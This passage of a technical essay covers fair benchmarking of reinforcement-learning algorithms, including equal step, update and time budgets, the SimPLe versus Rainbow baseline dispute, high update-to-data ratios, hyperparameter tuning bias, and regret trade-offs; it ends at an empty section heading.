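Environment steps are the right unit when collecting data is the main constraint, as with physical robots or very slow simulators. A step budget is also easy to reproduce on different machines. But a comparison at equal steps puts no limit on the computation between steps, and readers may not notice that a baseline made very few updates, which became an issue in a dispute over the Atari algorithms SimPLe and Rainbow.

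Gradient updates work well for comparing close variants of one algorithm that use the same networks and batch size. They are also the natural unit for offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed data set and takes no new steps. Batch size matters even there. One offline method in Chen and colleagues' library makes 500,000 updates with batches of 1,000, while most others make 1 million with batches of 256. That method therefore processes about twice as many examples as the others, despite making fewer updates.

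Hours are the most useful unit for someone who has a fast simulator and needs a working policy soon. The comparison should then use the hardware and number of parallel environments that this person would use, with a well-optimized implementation of each algorithm. A count of arithmetic operations depends less on the machine, but it often leaves out the simulator, which took most of the time in the sprinting experiment.

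Plotting the same runs against both steps and hours takes almost no extra work, since the training program only has to save the step count, update count and elapsed time at each evaluation. If the same algorithms lead on both plots, as TD3 and SAC did for the sprinter, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the budget is measured in steps or hours. If the order changes, as on finger-spin, the researcher has to say which budget the claim refers to.

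The runs also have to be long enough for both plots. If PPO and SAC stop after the same number of steps, PPO's curve against time may end long before SAC's, without showing what PPO would have achieved in the remaining hours. A researcher can avoid this by running each algorithm until it has reached both the common step limit and the common time limit. Reporting the simulator time per step and the time per update separately lets readers estimate the hours for their own simulator.

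## Baselines that were given too few updates

A limit on environment steps leaves the number of updates open, and in 2019 this loophole shaped a prominent result on Atari games.

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns a simulation of each game and practices inside it. SimPLe starts with 6,400 steps of random play and uses them to train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and the chosen action. PPO then trains a policy inside the world model, and the new policy plays the real game for another 6,400 steps, which go into the next round of training. After 15 rounds, SimPLe has taken 102,400 real steps, or just under two hours of play, and 15.2 million simulated ones.

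A simulated step took about 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 0.4 milliseconds in the ordinary Atari emulator. If the only goal were a good Atari player, it would be better to train for longer on the real game. The limit on real game steps makes sense because the games stand in for tasks where real data is hard to collect.

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow on 26 games. SimPLe had the higher score at 100,000 steps on 20 of them. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to match the score SimPLe reached after about 100,000, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many.

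Rainbow trained far less on its data, however. It waited 20,000 steps before learning and then made one update every four steps, so a run of 100,000 steps contained only 20,000 updates. Each update used 32 stored steps, for a total of 640,000 training examples. SimPLe's policy trained on about 24 times that many simulated steps.

### Tuning Rainbow on Pong

Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow by searching over five hyperparameters with two to four candidate values each, training five agents per setting on Pong for 1 million steps. The hyperparameters included the delay before learning (500, 5,000 or 20,000 steps) and the update frequency (every step or every fourth step). The longest delay and the lower frequency performed best, but the search included no setting with more than one update per step.

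The tuning runs lasted a million steps, which helps explain why such slow settings were chosen. A delay of 20,000 steps takes up 2% of a million-step budget but 20% of a 100,000-step budget. On Pong, where the maximum score is 21, the chosen settings averaged 20.6 after a million steps but −19.5 after 100,000, barely above the −20.4 of a random policy. Kaiser and colleagues explain that they tuned for a million steps because researchers had rarely tested the older methods on so little data. That was a reasonable starting point, but it meant the baseline was tuned for a different budget from the one used in the main comparison.

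### Two replies

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt SimPLe's advantage. A replay memory can answer the same kind of question as a world model: what happened after this action in this situation? If a world model matched the stored data perfectly and the agent queried it only about situations and actions in the memory, its updates would be the same as those from replay. An imperfect model used in this way should therefore not do better than replay, provided both get the same amount of training. The argument doesn't fully cover SimPLe, which starts its simulations from real situations but usually continues them for 50 steps and can reach situations the agent has never seen.

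To test the idea, van Hasselt and colleagues built a data-efficient version of Rainbow. It makes one update per step and starts learning after 1,600 steps. It also uses longer multi-step returns, so the target for each value estimate sums the next 20 real rewards, instead of 3, before adding an estimate of the later rewards.

This version of Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and exceeded it by about 25% after 100,000. The text reports a win on 17 of the 26 games, but the table of scores shows 16. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur 33% of the time, so the number of wins was weak evidence that Rainbow was better. The comparison did show that SimPLe's large lead depended on the baseline.

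Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, went further and made eight updates per step. This agent, OTRainbow (short for "overtrained Rainbow"), beat SimPLe on 13 games and lost on 13. It finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. OTRainbow's median human-normalized score was 20.4%, compared with 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow that Kaiser and colleagues had tuned. But averaging Kielak's normalized scores over the games, instead of taking the median, puts SimPLe ahead, 37% to 29%.

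| | Tuned baseline | Data-efficient Rainbow | OTRainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per step | 1/4 | 1 | 8 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Real rewards per target | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Updates in 100,000 steps | 20,000 | 98,400 | 640,000 |
| Training examples | 640,000 | 3.1 million | 20.5 million |
| Games won against SimPLe's final scores | 6 | 13 | 13 |

The last row uses SimPLe's final scores, which were better than those available to van Hasselt and colleagues. For the final version, Kaiser and colleagues trained the world model five times as long on the same number of real steps. Four games then went from Rainbow to SimPLe and one went the other way, which turned Rainbow's 16 to 10 lead into a 13 to 13 tie. SimPLe had also benefited from more training on the same data. In the final version, Kaiser and colleagues accept that the two improved Rainbows are on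 a par with SimPLe.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the reversal. Castro (2025) writes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that proper tuning made Rainbow significantly stronger than SimPLe, but the two had the same number of wins when the final scores were used.

A striking result on a single game can be unreliable. On Freeway, SimPLe averaged 16.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7, because some runs learned to cross the road and others didn't. In one failed run, the chicken walked to the second lane and waited for a car to hit it. Data-efficient Rainbow averaged 27.9 and OTRainbow 25, but SimPLe's average has a standard error of 7, so either gap could be due to chance.

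### Did the extra updates cause the improvement?

Kielak concludes that most of the recent gains in data efficiency came only from making more updates per step. The main comparisons can't establish this, because Data-efficient Rainbow and OTRainbow also changed other settings. Data-efficient Rainbow used longer multi-step returns, a smaller network and a higher learning rate, and it started learning earlier. OTRainbow phased out random exploration over 50,000 steps. If this phase is longer than the run, the agent is still acting partly at random when training ends.

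OTRainbow also refreshed its target network more often. DQN and algorithms based on it calculate the targets for their value estimates with an older copy of the network, which stabilizes learning because it changes less often. The tuned baseline refreshed this copy every 8,000 steps, or about ten times in a run of 100,000, while OTRainbow refreshed it every 500 steps. Data-efficient Rainbow schedules refreshes by the number of updates, so making updates more frequent also makes refreshes more frequent.

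An appendix by van Hasselt and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They kept the returns at 20 steps and compared updating at every step with updating at every fourth step. Updating at every step worked much better, and the gap was larger than any they found between return lengths of 5, 10 and 20 steps. They also tried updating every fourth step with batches four times as large, so that the agent processed the same number of examples. This did significantly worse than frequent small updates, which suggests that the number of updates mattered, not just the amount of data processed.

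What remains unknown is whether more updates would have rescued the original baseline. Answering that takes four groups of runs:

| | One update per four steps | One update per step |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's other settings | Kaiser and colleagues | missing |
| Data-efficient Rainbow's other settings | van Hasselt and colleagues | van Hasselt and colleagues |

The missing group would take 130 runs, five on each of 26 games. If it does much better than the group to its left, the baseline's main problem was too few updates. If it does only slightly better, extra updates help mainly in combination with the other changes. To test SimPLe's own advantage, one would also vary the amount of simulated training and check whether SimPLe still beats Rainbow when both policies receive the same number of updates.

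There is already some evidence that performance depends on more than the number of updates. Judging by the 100-run comparison described earlier, data-efficient Rainbow (DER) may be a better algorithm than OTRainbow (OTR), even though it makes less than a sixth as many updates at the published settings.

Kielak ran a second comparison, with 2.5 million steps per game. EBU, a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes backwards, had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games. Against Kielak's version of DQN, which made one update per step, EBU won on only 14 games and lost on 11. But Kielak's version scored lower than standard DQN on nine games, including Krull, where it scored 8,775 and standard DQN scored 24,109. Kielak had also changed the exploration and the target network, so the extra updates may not have caused the lower scores, but other experiments show that too many updates can seriously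 harm performance.

### When more updates make an agent worse

A replay memory gives early data more influence than late data. If the memory keeps everything and the agent draws from it uniformly, each of t stored steps appears in a batch of size b about b/t times on average. With ρ updates per step and T steps in total, the step collected at time i appears in training about

ρ × b × ln(T/i)

times. With SAC's batches of 256, one update per step and a run of 100,000 steps, the agent uses the 1,000th step about 1,180 times and the 50,000th about 180 times. At 32 updates per step, those numbers rise to about 38,000 and 5,700. The early steps come from a nearly random policy, so the network trains hardest on some of the least useful data.

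Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues argue in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that agents overfit to early experience and then fail to learn from later experience. They had an SAC agent collect 100 steps on a simulated four-legged runner, updated it 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

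That is far more extreme than any practical setting, so they also trained SAC on the same task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored data to a new agent with fresh weights and otherwise identical settings, and the new agent learned quickly. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its network could no longer learn from it.

This suggests a simple remedy, resetting the network periodically while keeping the replay memory. Nikishin and colleagues reset all of SAC's weights to new random values every 200,000 steps. For SPR, the Atari algorithm from the earlier comparison on 26 games, they reset only the last layer, every 20,000 steps. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps because the stored data remains. Emptying the memory as well did a lot of harm.

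| Algorithm and tasks | IQM without resets | IQM with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k | 0.380 (0.36 to 0.39) | 0.478 (0.46 to 0.51) |
| SAC, simulated control | 501 (389 to 609) | 656 (549 to 753) |
| DrQ, simulated control from images | 569 (475 to 662) | 762 (704 to 815) |

The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, computed from 20 runs per game for SPR and ten runs per task for the others. Each version used the best update-to-data ratio and return length that the researchers found for it, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same settings for every version.

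The benefit of resets depended strongly on the number of updates per step. Resets improved SPR by over 40% at four updates per step, and SAC by over 100% at 32. SAC performed best at 32 updates per step, but only with resets. The benefit also varied by task. On cheetah-run, a simulated running task, SAC learned well without resets and gained nothing from them.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) question whether overfitting is the right explanation. An overfitted network should give accurate values for the data it has seen. They collected 1,000 random steps on finger-spin and made 25,000 to 100,000 SAC updates on them. The value estimates became far too large even for those steps. Rewards on this task lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so apart from SAC's small bonus for randomness, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99)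 = 100.

Their explanation is a feedback loop:

1. The actor picks actions that the value network rates highly, including some that never occur in the data.
2. The value network overrates a few of these unfamiliar actions.
3. Those errors enter the targets for familiar actions and push their estimates up too.
4. The optimizer's momentum, which carries each change over into later updates, makes the errors grow faster.

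New data would eventually correct the errors, but they can grow large first when there are many updates between steps. When Hussing and colleagues made the actor stay close to actions in the data, the estimates diverged much less, which supports this account, although the constraint didn't stop the divergence completely. In ordinary training on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step, values also diverged at arbitrary times, not just near the start, which is hard to explain by early data alone.

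Hussing and colleagues found that agents could recover from the excessive early training, although it took a long time, and some got stuck. Their remedy rescales the output of the value network's last hidden layer to length 1, so only the final layer sets the size of the estimates. On 15 control tasks with ten seeds each, this method with 8 updates per step performed about as well as resets with 32.

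The two explanations are partly compatible, since Nikishin and colleagues also observed diverging values and found that resets fixed them. Under either one, raising a baseline's ratio without a remedy can make the baseline weaker, so a fair comparison needs a ratio that suits each algorithm. When an algorithm uses resets, the timing of evaluation also matters, because a score measured just after a reset can be far too low.

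### Choosing the ratio

In supervised learning, a researcher can stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (2023) points out that this doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, where the data set keeps growing and its quality depends on the current policy. The paper instead adjusts the ratio of updates to data during training to limit overfitting in a world model.

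More recent work tries to predict a good ratio from small experiments. In experiments with SAC and two other off-policy algorithms, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* found that the number of steps D needed to reach a given score follows

D(ρ) ≈ D_min + (β/ρ)^α,

where ρ is the update-to-data ratio, D_min is the data needed however much the agent trains on it, and β and α are constants fitted to each task and score. More updates reduce the data requirement, but with diminishing returns. The compute needed generally rises with ρ.

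As an invented example, let D_min be 100,000 steps and α be 0.5, and suppose that an agent with one update per step needs 500,000 steps. If an update takes 4 milliseconds, the best ratio depends on the time per environment step:

| Updates per step | Steps needed | Updates needed | Hours at 0.02 ms per step | Hours at 100 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 1.3 | 9.7 |
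| 16 | 200,000 | 3.2 million | 3.6 | 9.1 |

One update per step is best with a fast simulator, but with a robot that acts ten times a second, doing 16 updates per step instead of one saves more than five hours. A researcher can train at a few update-to-step ratios, fit the curve, and pick the ratio with the lowest total cost of data and compute. The fitted curves also predicted the requirements at larger ratios and budgets than those used for fitting.

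These predictions assume that the other settings change with the ratio. The best learning rate and batch size both fall as the ratio rises. Fu and colleagues found that the best batch size also grows with the network, varying about 40-fold across model sizes at eight updates per step, though for any one model a fairly wide range of batch sizes works well. An ablation that raises only the ratio can therefore underestimate the benefit of extra updates, so it makes sense to also run one with the learning rate and batch size adjusted.

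The typical number of updates per environment step has changed considerably since the SimPLe dispute. *R2R2* (2026) describes a ratio of at most 1 as standard for older off-policy algorithms and about 20 as the recent trend. Methods that make the higher ratios possible include averaging over several value networks, adding data from a learned model, and normalizing the signals inside the network. In fast parallel simulators, the trend is toward lower ratios, such as FlashSAC's two updates per 1,024 steps. A paper that compares a new method at 20 updates per step with ordinary SAC at one would repeat the 2019 problem of giving the baseline too few updates.

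In language-model training, the corresponding choice is how many updates to make on each batch of sampled answers. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested 8 and 16 updates per batch on a number puzzle called Countdown. It compared GRPO with a new method, LGPO, which uses the likelihood of whole answers to filter out harmful updates. All runs remained stable for their full 400 or 800 training steps, and LGPO scored higher at both settings. LGPO would probably degrade with many more updates per batch, because the answers would come from an increasingly outdated policy and correcting for that would matter more.

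### Atari 100k today

SimPLe introduced the 100,000-step budget that became the standard Atari 100k benchmark. Castro notes that some agents have exceeded human performance on it and that many researchers now consider Atari saturated.

Whether an agent exceeds the human level can depend on whether its scores are summarized by the mean or the median. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares six agents that learn a world model. All six have a mean score above the human level, from 125% to 157%, but a median below it, from 37% to 71%, so each agent still falls short of the human on at least half of the games. The paper's own agent, also called DyMoDreamer, has the highest mean (156.6%) and the highest median (71.3%).

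Researchers still use Rainbow as a baseline, now in stronger versions. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares its new agent with an enhanced Rainbow over five seeds. The new agent scores much higher on Boxing (75 against 28), but the enhanced Rainbow scores higher on BattleZone (12,422 against 4,880), and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

Freeway is still difficult. Four of the six world-model agents score 0 on it, although SimPLe averaged 16.7 and data-efficient Rainbow 27.9. A random policy almost never gets the chicken across the road, so an agent given extra updates may still have no reward to learn from, as in PPO's failed runs on pendulum-swingup.

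## Tuning effort as part of the budget

A baseline can also lose because nobody tuned its hyperparameters for the task. Tuning takes training runs, so it is part of the budget. A researcher may give two algorithms the same budget for their final runs after trying 100 settings for one and only the default for the other.

### Defaults from another task or a longer run

Patterson and colleagues use Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, to show how a poorly tuned baseline can make a new algorithm look better than it is. They imagine a researcher who has invented an algorithm called DeepQ, a simple Q-learning agent with a neural network, and compares it with a freely available DQN whose default settings suit some other task. DeepQ seems much better, but when Patterson and colleagues retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, it improved so much that DeepQ's apparent advantage disappeared.

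Patterson and colleagues also repeated a published comparison between SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah, with 30 runs instead of five. They gave DDPG settings tuned for this task in another code library, along with a different kind of exploration noise, and it did far better than in the original paper. An initial phase of 10,000 random actions also mattered. Several examples in SAC's published code include this phase, but the paper doesn't mention it. When neither algorithm had it, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Tuning may not explain the whole original gap, because Patterson and colleagues also found a possible bug that could have lowered DDPG's performance.

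Defaults chosen for a longer run can do similar harm, as they did to Rainbow in the SimPLe comparison. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how well settings carry over by varying 12 hyperparameters of two DQN descendants, DER and a version of DrQ, on 26 Atari games. They did about 108,000 runs, some lasting 100,000 steps and others 10 million.

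A hyperparameter's consistency score is calculated by ranking its values under each condition. The difference between each value's highest and lowest rank is divided by the largest possible difference, and the results are averaged over all values. A score of 0 means that the values rank in the same order under every condition.

- Between the two agents, all scores were below 0.5, and the best values mostly carried over. The agents are close relatives, so this says little about carrying settings from DQN to PPO.
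- Between short and long runs, the best values mostly did not carry over. Even the order of values for Adam's epsilon changed, although this small constant is mainly there to keep the optimizer numerically stable.
- Between games, the scores were highest. The best batch sizes on Kangaroo were among the worst on Gopher.

Castro argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its settings than on its mathematical properties. For example, Castro notes that DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced only its optimizer. Castro also cites Obando-Ceron and colleagues as evidence that settings change the ranking of algorithms, but they ranked hyperparameter values within each agent. The experiments on Lunar Lander and HalfCheetah are more direct evidence.

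A default can fail even if it is close to a good setting. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) trained DQN, PPO and SAC with 256 settings each, using ten seeds per setting and up to 21 tasks. Only two to four hyperparameters had much influence on most tasks, but they differed from task to task. For DQN on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some settings that did very well were right next to others that nearly failed.

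Tuning a baseline doesn't require sophisticated software. With a budget of 32 full training runs, Becktepe and colleagues found that random search did about as well as a leading optimizer on PPO and SAC, though not on DQN. A random draw of 32 settings has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of including at least one from the best 10%.

### How choosing the best creates a gap

Suppose 20 settings of an algorithm are equally good, each with mean score μ and standard deviation σ across seeds. A researcher runs each setting on three seeds and reports the highest of the 20 averages.

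An average of three runs has a standard deviation of σ/√3, or about 0.58σ. If the scores are normally distributed, the probability that all 20 averages fall below μ + zσ/√3 is

Φ(z)²⁰,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This reaches 50% at z ≈ 1.82, so the highest average is as likely to be above that point as below it. Its expected value is slightly higher, at z ≈ 1.87. The reported score therefore overstates performance by

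1.87 × σ/√3 ≈ 1.08σ

on average. The overstatement grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of seeds:

| Settings tried | 1 seed each | 3 seeds each | 10 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.67σ | 0.37σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 1.08σ | 0.59σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.45σ | 0.79σ |

If the baseline is tried with only one setting, an identical algorithm tried with 20 settings will appear to be 1.08σ better. That is more than SAC's lead of 0.93σ over TD3 in the experiment with 192 runs of each algorithm.

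Giving both algorithms 20 settings removes this gap only if their scores vary by the same amount. In the invented PPO and SAC example, the standard deviations were 150 and 300. Choosing the best of 20 equally good settings would add about 160 points to PPO's score and 320 to SAC's, giving SAC an unearned lead of 160 points.

Real settings differ in quality, so the overstatement is usually smaller than in the table. If one setting is far better than the rest, it will win almost every time and luck will hardly matter.

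The remedy is to rerun the chosen setting on fresh seeds and report only those runs. Because these runs weren't used to choose the setting, their average is an unbiased estimate of its performance. In the example, the researcher would make 60 tuning runs and then perhaps ten new ones.

Patterson and colleagues recommend this procedure as a starting point but note two drawbacks. The chosen setting may not be the best one, so the new runs tend to underestimate what the algorithm can do. The confidence interval computed from those runs also leaves out the uncertainty about which setting is best.

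They suggest including that uncertainty by resampling the tuning runs many times and taking the highest average each time. This shows how much the tuned score could vary. But the average of these maxima can't be lower than the original maximum, so the overstatement remains and fresh seeds are still necessary.

### Choosing the best seed

Reporting only the best seed inflates a score in the same way as reporting the best of several equally good settings with one run each. With 20 seeds of one setting, the best run will score about 1.87σ above the mean. If a researcher runs 30 seeds and reports the best five, their average will be about 1.45σ too high. Reusing a lucky seed would not improve another user's results on a new task.

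Patterson and colleagues deliberately made this error while trying to reproduce SAC's published results on HalfCheetah. Averaging the best five of 30 runs matched those results more closely than averaging all 30, especially in the width of the shaded band. The band runs from the lowest score to the highest, and for normally distributed scores the expected range of five runs is only 57% of that of 30. Five unselected runs would usually give a narrow band too, so the closer match doesn't show that Haarnoja and colleagues selected seeds.

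Someone who needs one working robot controller can reasonably train 20 and keep the best. The result then describes that controller, which took 20 training runs to produce and still needs testing on new episodes.

### The best of n settings

Fresh seeds remove the overstatement from tuning, but a longer search can still find a setting that really is better. A tuning-budget curve shows how much a search of a given size can be expected to find. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, define it as the expected score of the best of n randomly drawn settings:

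B(n) = E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)],

where V₁ to Vₙ are the scores of the settings. Drawing the curve takes no extra training if the researcher has already tried N random settings. With their scores sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N, the estimate is

B(n) ≈ Σ vᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn from the N observed ones, allowing repeats. The formula requires independent random draws, so it doesn't work for hand tuning, where each choice depends on earlier results.

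Suppose half of algorithm A's settings score 500 and half score 600, while 10% of algorithm B's settings score 900 and the rest score 300. The expected best score after trying n randomly chosen settings is then 600 − 100 × 0.5ⁿ for A and 900 − 600 × 0.9ⁿ for B.

| Settings tried | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 360 |
| 3 | 588 | 463 |
| 5 | 597 | 546 |
| 7 | 599 | 613 |
| 10 | 600 | 691 |
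| 20 | 600 | 827 |

A is the better choice for someone who can try up to six settings, and B is better from seven onward. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten settings, and a neural network did better with more.

Noise can also make the curve rise. With 20 equally good settings and three seeds each, it would rise by about 1.08σ. Using more seeds per setting or averaging each setting's score over several tasks reduces this effect.

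Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues averaged over tasks when they drew such curves in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (November 2026). They compared SAC with six variants that differ in how they train the value network, and included PPO and PQN, a relative of DQN that replaces the replay memory with many parallel environments. They trained most algorithms with 64 settings on each task, using three or five seeds, for about 27,000 runs in all.

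On seven tasks with continuous actions, the SAC variant SAC-λ-R led at every tuning budget. It trains on stored sequences of steps and combines returns of several lengths into each target. On seven tasks with discrete actions, SAC and most of its variants had almost the same curve, and PQN gained most from trying additional settings.

The researchers centered the search on a setting tuned for SAC, which makes SAC-λ-R's lead over SAC more convincing. But PPO and PQN might do better in a search designed for them. Kleuker and colleagues warn that moving the center can change how the methods rank.

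### One setting for all tasks

Tuning an algorithm separately on each task shows how well it can do with expert attention. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, instead allow each algorithm one setting for all tasks:

1. Run every setting on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all runs on that task, across algorithms and settings, that scored lower.
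3. Choose the setting with the highest average over tasks.
4. Rerun that setting on every task with many more seeds, such as 100.

Choosing one setting for all tasks is less noisy than tuning each task separately, because each setting's average includes runs from every task. With three seeds on each of six tasks, each average uses 18 runs instead of three. If scores have the same standard deviation σ across seeds on every task, the expected overstatement of the chosen setting's score, when picking among 20 equally good settings, falls from 1.08σ to 0.44σ.

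Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six small tasks, using two neural-network algorithms and two simpler ones. They ran every combination of algorithm, setting and task 250 times and treated those results as the truth. Then they drew smaller samples to simulate 10,000 papers.

Tuning separately on each task with three seeds per setting put the four algorithms in the wrong order in 7% of the simulated papers on CartPole and 54% on Cliff World. With 30 seeds, the error rate on Acrobot was still 22%. With cross-environment tuning, three seeds per setting and 250 evaluation runs per task were enough to find the correct overall order in all 10,000 papers. But an overall order is easier to establish than an order on one task, and the results on individual tasks remained less consistent.

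Cross-environment tuning favors algorithms with one dependable setting over those that need different settings for different tasks, even if those settings are easy to find. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned separately on each task. When it had to use one setting for all tasks, the setting with the best average performance did worse than a random policy on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. This matters to someone who can't retune, but much less to someone with a single task and plenty of computing time.

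Kleuker and colleagues measured the same weakness on continuous tasks by comparing the best separately tuned scores with those of the best shared setting. Sharing one setting lowered scores by about 14% for SAC-λ-R, 18% for SAC and 38% for PPO. Since the search centered on SAC's settings, PPO's drop could be smaller in another search.

The method can also show that a supposed improvement makes little difference. Patterson and colleagues (2024) used it on 28 Control Suite tasks to compare two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG, one independent at each step and the other changing gradually over time. They tried 36 settings with three runs per task, then evaluated the chosen setting with 30. The two versions showed no meaningful difference in average performance.

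Tuning on a few tasks and testing on the rest takes less compute. Castro recommends separate sets of games for tuning and evaluation, so that settings fitted to the test games don't inflate the final score. But if the tuning set is small, the result can depend on which tasks are in it. When Patterson and colleagues (2024) tuned on two random tasks out of six, the ranking varied greatly, even with 100 runs per setting.

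Kleuker and colleagues avoid both problems by tuning on all tasks but one and scoring the chosen setting on the remaining task, for each task in turn. On continuous tasks, SAC-λ-R kept about 75% of the score it reached when tuned on each task separately, while PPO kept less than half.

### Equal trials, equal compute or default settings

Patterson and colleagues recommend at least testing the same number of settings for every algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter tested at six values, another with two hyperparameters might be tested at three values of one and two of the other, also for six settings. The second algorithm gets a coarser search, but its users would face the same difficulty.

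The same number of trials can require very different amounts of computation. In the experiment on six small tasks, each neural-network algorithm had 48 settings at 20 minutes per run, and each simpler algorithm had 72 settings at two minutes per run. Trying every setting once on one task took 16 hours for a neural-network algorithm and 2.4 hours for a simpler one, so the simpler algorithms got 50% more trials in less than a sixth of the computing time.

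With equal compute, more settings can be tried for the algorithm that needs less compute per run. In the Walker2d timings by Chen and colleagues, a SAC run took twice as long as a PPO run, so 40 PPO settings could be tried in the time needed for 20 SAC settings. Equal compute matches the choice of a user with a fixed number of hours, but the result depends on the hardware and the code. Trying more settings also gives more chances to select one that did well by luck, which makes fresh evaluation seeds even more important.

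A tuning-budget curve can show both comparisons from the same runs. To plot it against compute, a researcher multiplies the number of settings by the average compute needed to test one. Dodge and colleagues did this for three versions of a sentiment classifier. The version that used the least compute per setting was best with less than two hours of tuning, one that used more was best with between six hours and a day, and the one that used the most was best with ten days.

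Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials makes sense for close variants with similar running times, but giving each the same amount of compute is more informative when running times differ a lot. Neither method accounts for the months an inventor may have spent adjusting a new algorithm before the recorded search began. Patterson and colleagues therefore advise spending extra effort on tuning the baseline and using tasks on which the baseline's inventors got good results. The same concern applies to ablations, which remove one component to see whether it matters. If the researcher keeps settings tuned for the full algorithm, the reduced version may fail only because it needs different settings.

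Comparing algorithms with their default settings is reasonable when the question is which software package to install. It also suits users who can't experiment, such as a data center operator who wants an agent to control the cooling. But the result applies to the packages, including whatever tuning went into their defaults, and doesn't show which underlying algorithm is better.

Default settings can change the task. Castro notes that in Atari games with several lives, the libraries CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end an episode when the player loses one life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue until the game is over. This choice alone can greatly affect DQN's score. An as-shipped comparison should therefore use the same task rules and evaluation procedure for every package, and leave only the algorithms' own settings at their defaults.

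## When longer training changes the ranking

With enough seeds, equal budgets and careful tuning, a researcher can establish which algorithm is better after a given amount of training, but the other may be better after ten times as much.

Longer training can change which of two algorithms ranks higher, for example in a hypothetical maze with 10,000 cells. Algorithm A groups the cells into 100 blocks and learns one value per block, while algorithm B learns a separate value for every cell. Each visit to a cell improves A's estimate for 100 cells, so A soon heads in roughly the right direction. But it can't distinguish a cell beside a door from a cell behind a wall in the same block, however long it trains. B has 100 times as many values to learn, so it wanders for much longer, but it can eventually find the shortest path from any cell.

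Differences in exploration can also change the ranking as training continues. An agent that stops exploring as soon as it finds some reward scores well early but may never discover a larger reward farther away.

### The price of more features

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, turns the trade-off between speed and accuracy into a theorem. It builds on a result from *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) about algorithms that estimate values as a weighted sum of d fixed features. Regret is the total return an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. On the hardest problems of this kind, even the best algorithm has a regret of about

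d√K + √d · I · K,

leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode. I is the approximation error, which measures how far the features fall short of representing the values they need to represent, even with unlimited data.

The term d√K is the loss from learning d weights. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its contribution to each new episode shrinks toward zero. The other term adds a loss of √d · I to every episode, and more training doesn't reduce this loss.

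Suppose one algorithm has 25 features and an approximation error of 0.032, and another has 100 features and an error of 0.001. Their permanent losses per episode are √25 × 0.032 = 0.16 and √100 × 0.001 = 0.01. With subscript 1 for the smaller algorithm and 2 for the larger, the regrets are equal when

√K = (d₂ − d₁) / (√d₁ · I₁ − √d₂ · I₂) = 75 / 0.15 = 500,

which is after 250,000 episodes.

Regret is a running total, so the larger algorithm starts losing less per episode before its total regret becomes lower. If regret followed the formula exactly, the loss in the current episode would be the slope of regret, d/(2√K) + √d · I. The two algorithms' slopes are equal at √K = 250, which is K = 62,500 episodes.

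| Episodes | Regret so far, 25 features | Regret so far, 100 features | Current loss, 25 features | Current loss, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 11,400 | 20,400 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 62,500 | 16,250 | 25,625 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 250,000 | 52,500 | 52,500 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 185,000 | 110,000 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Under this formula, the ranking by total reward always takes four times as many episodes to reverse as the ranking by current performance. Scoring algorithms by their average reward over all of training can therefore favor the fast starter long after the other algorithm has begun to perform better.

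### What the theorem proves

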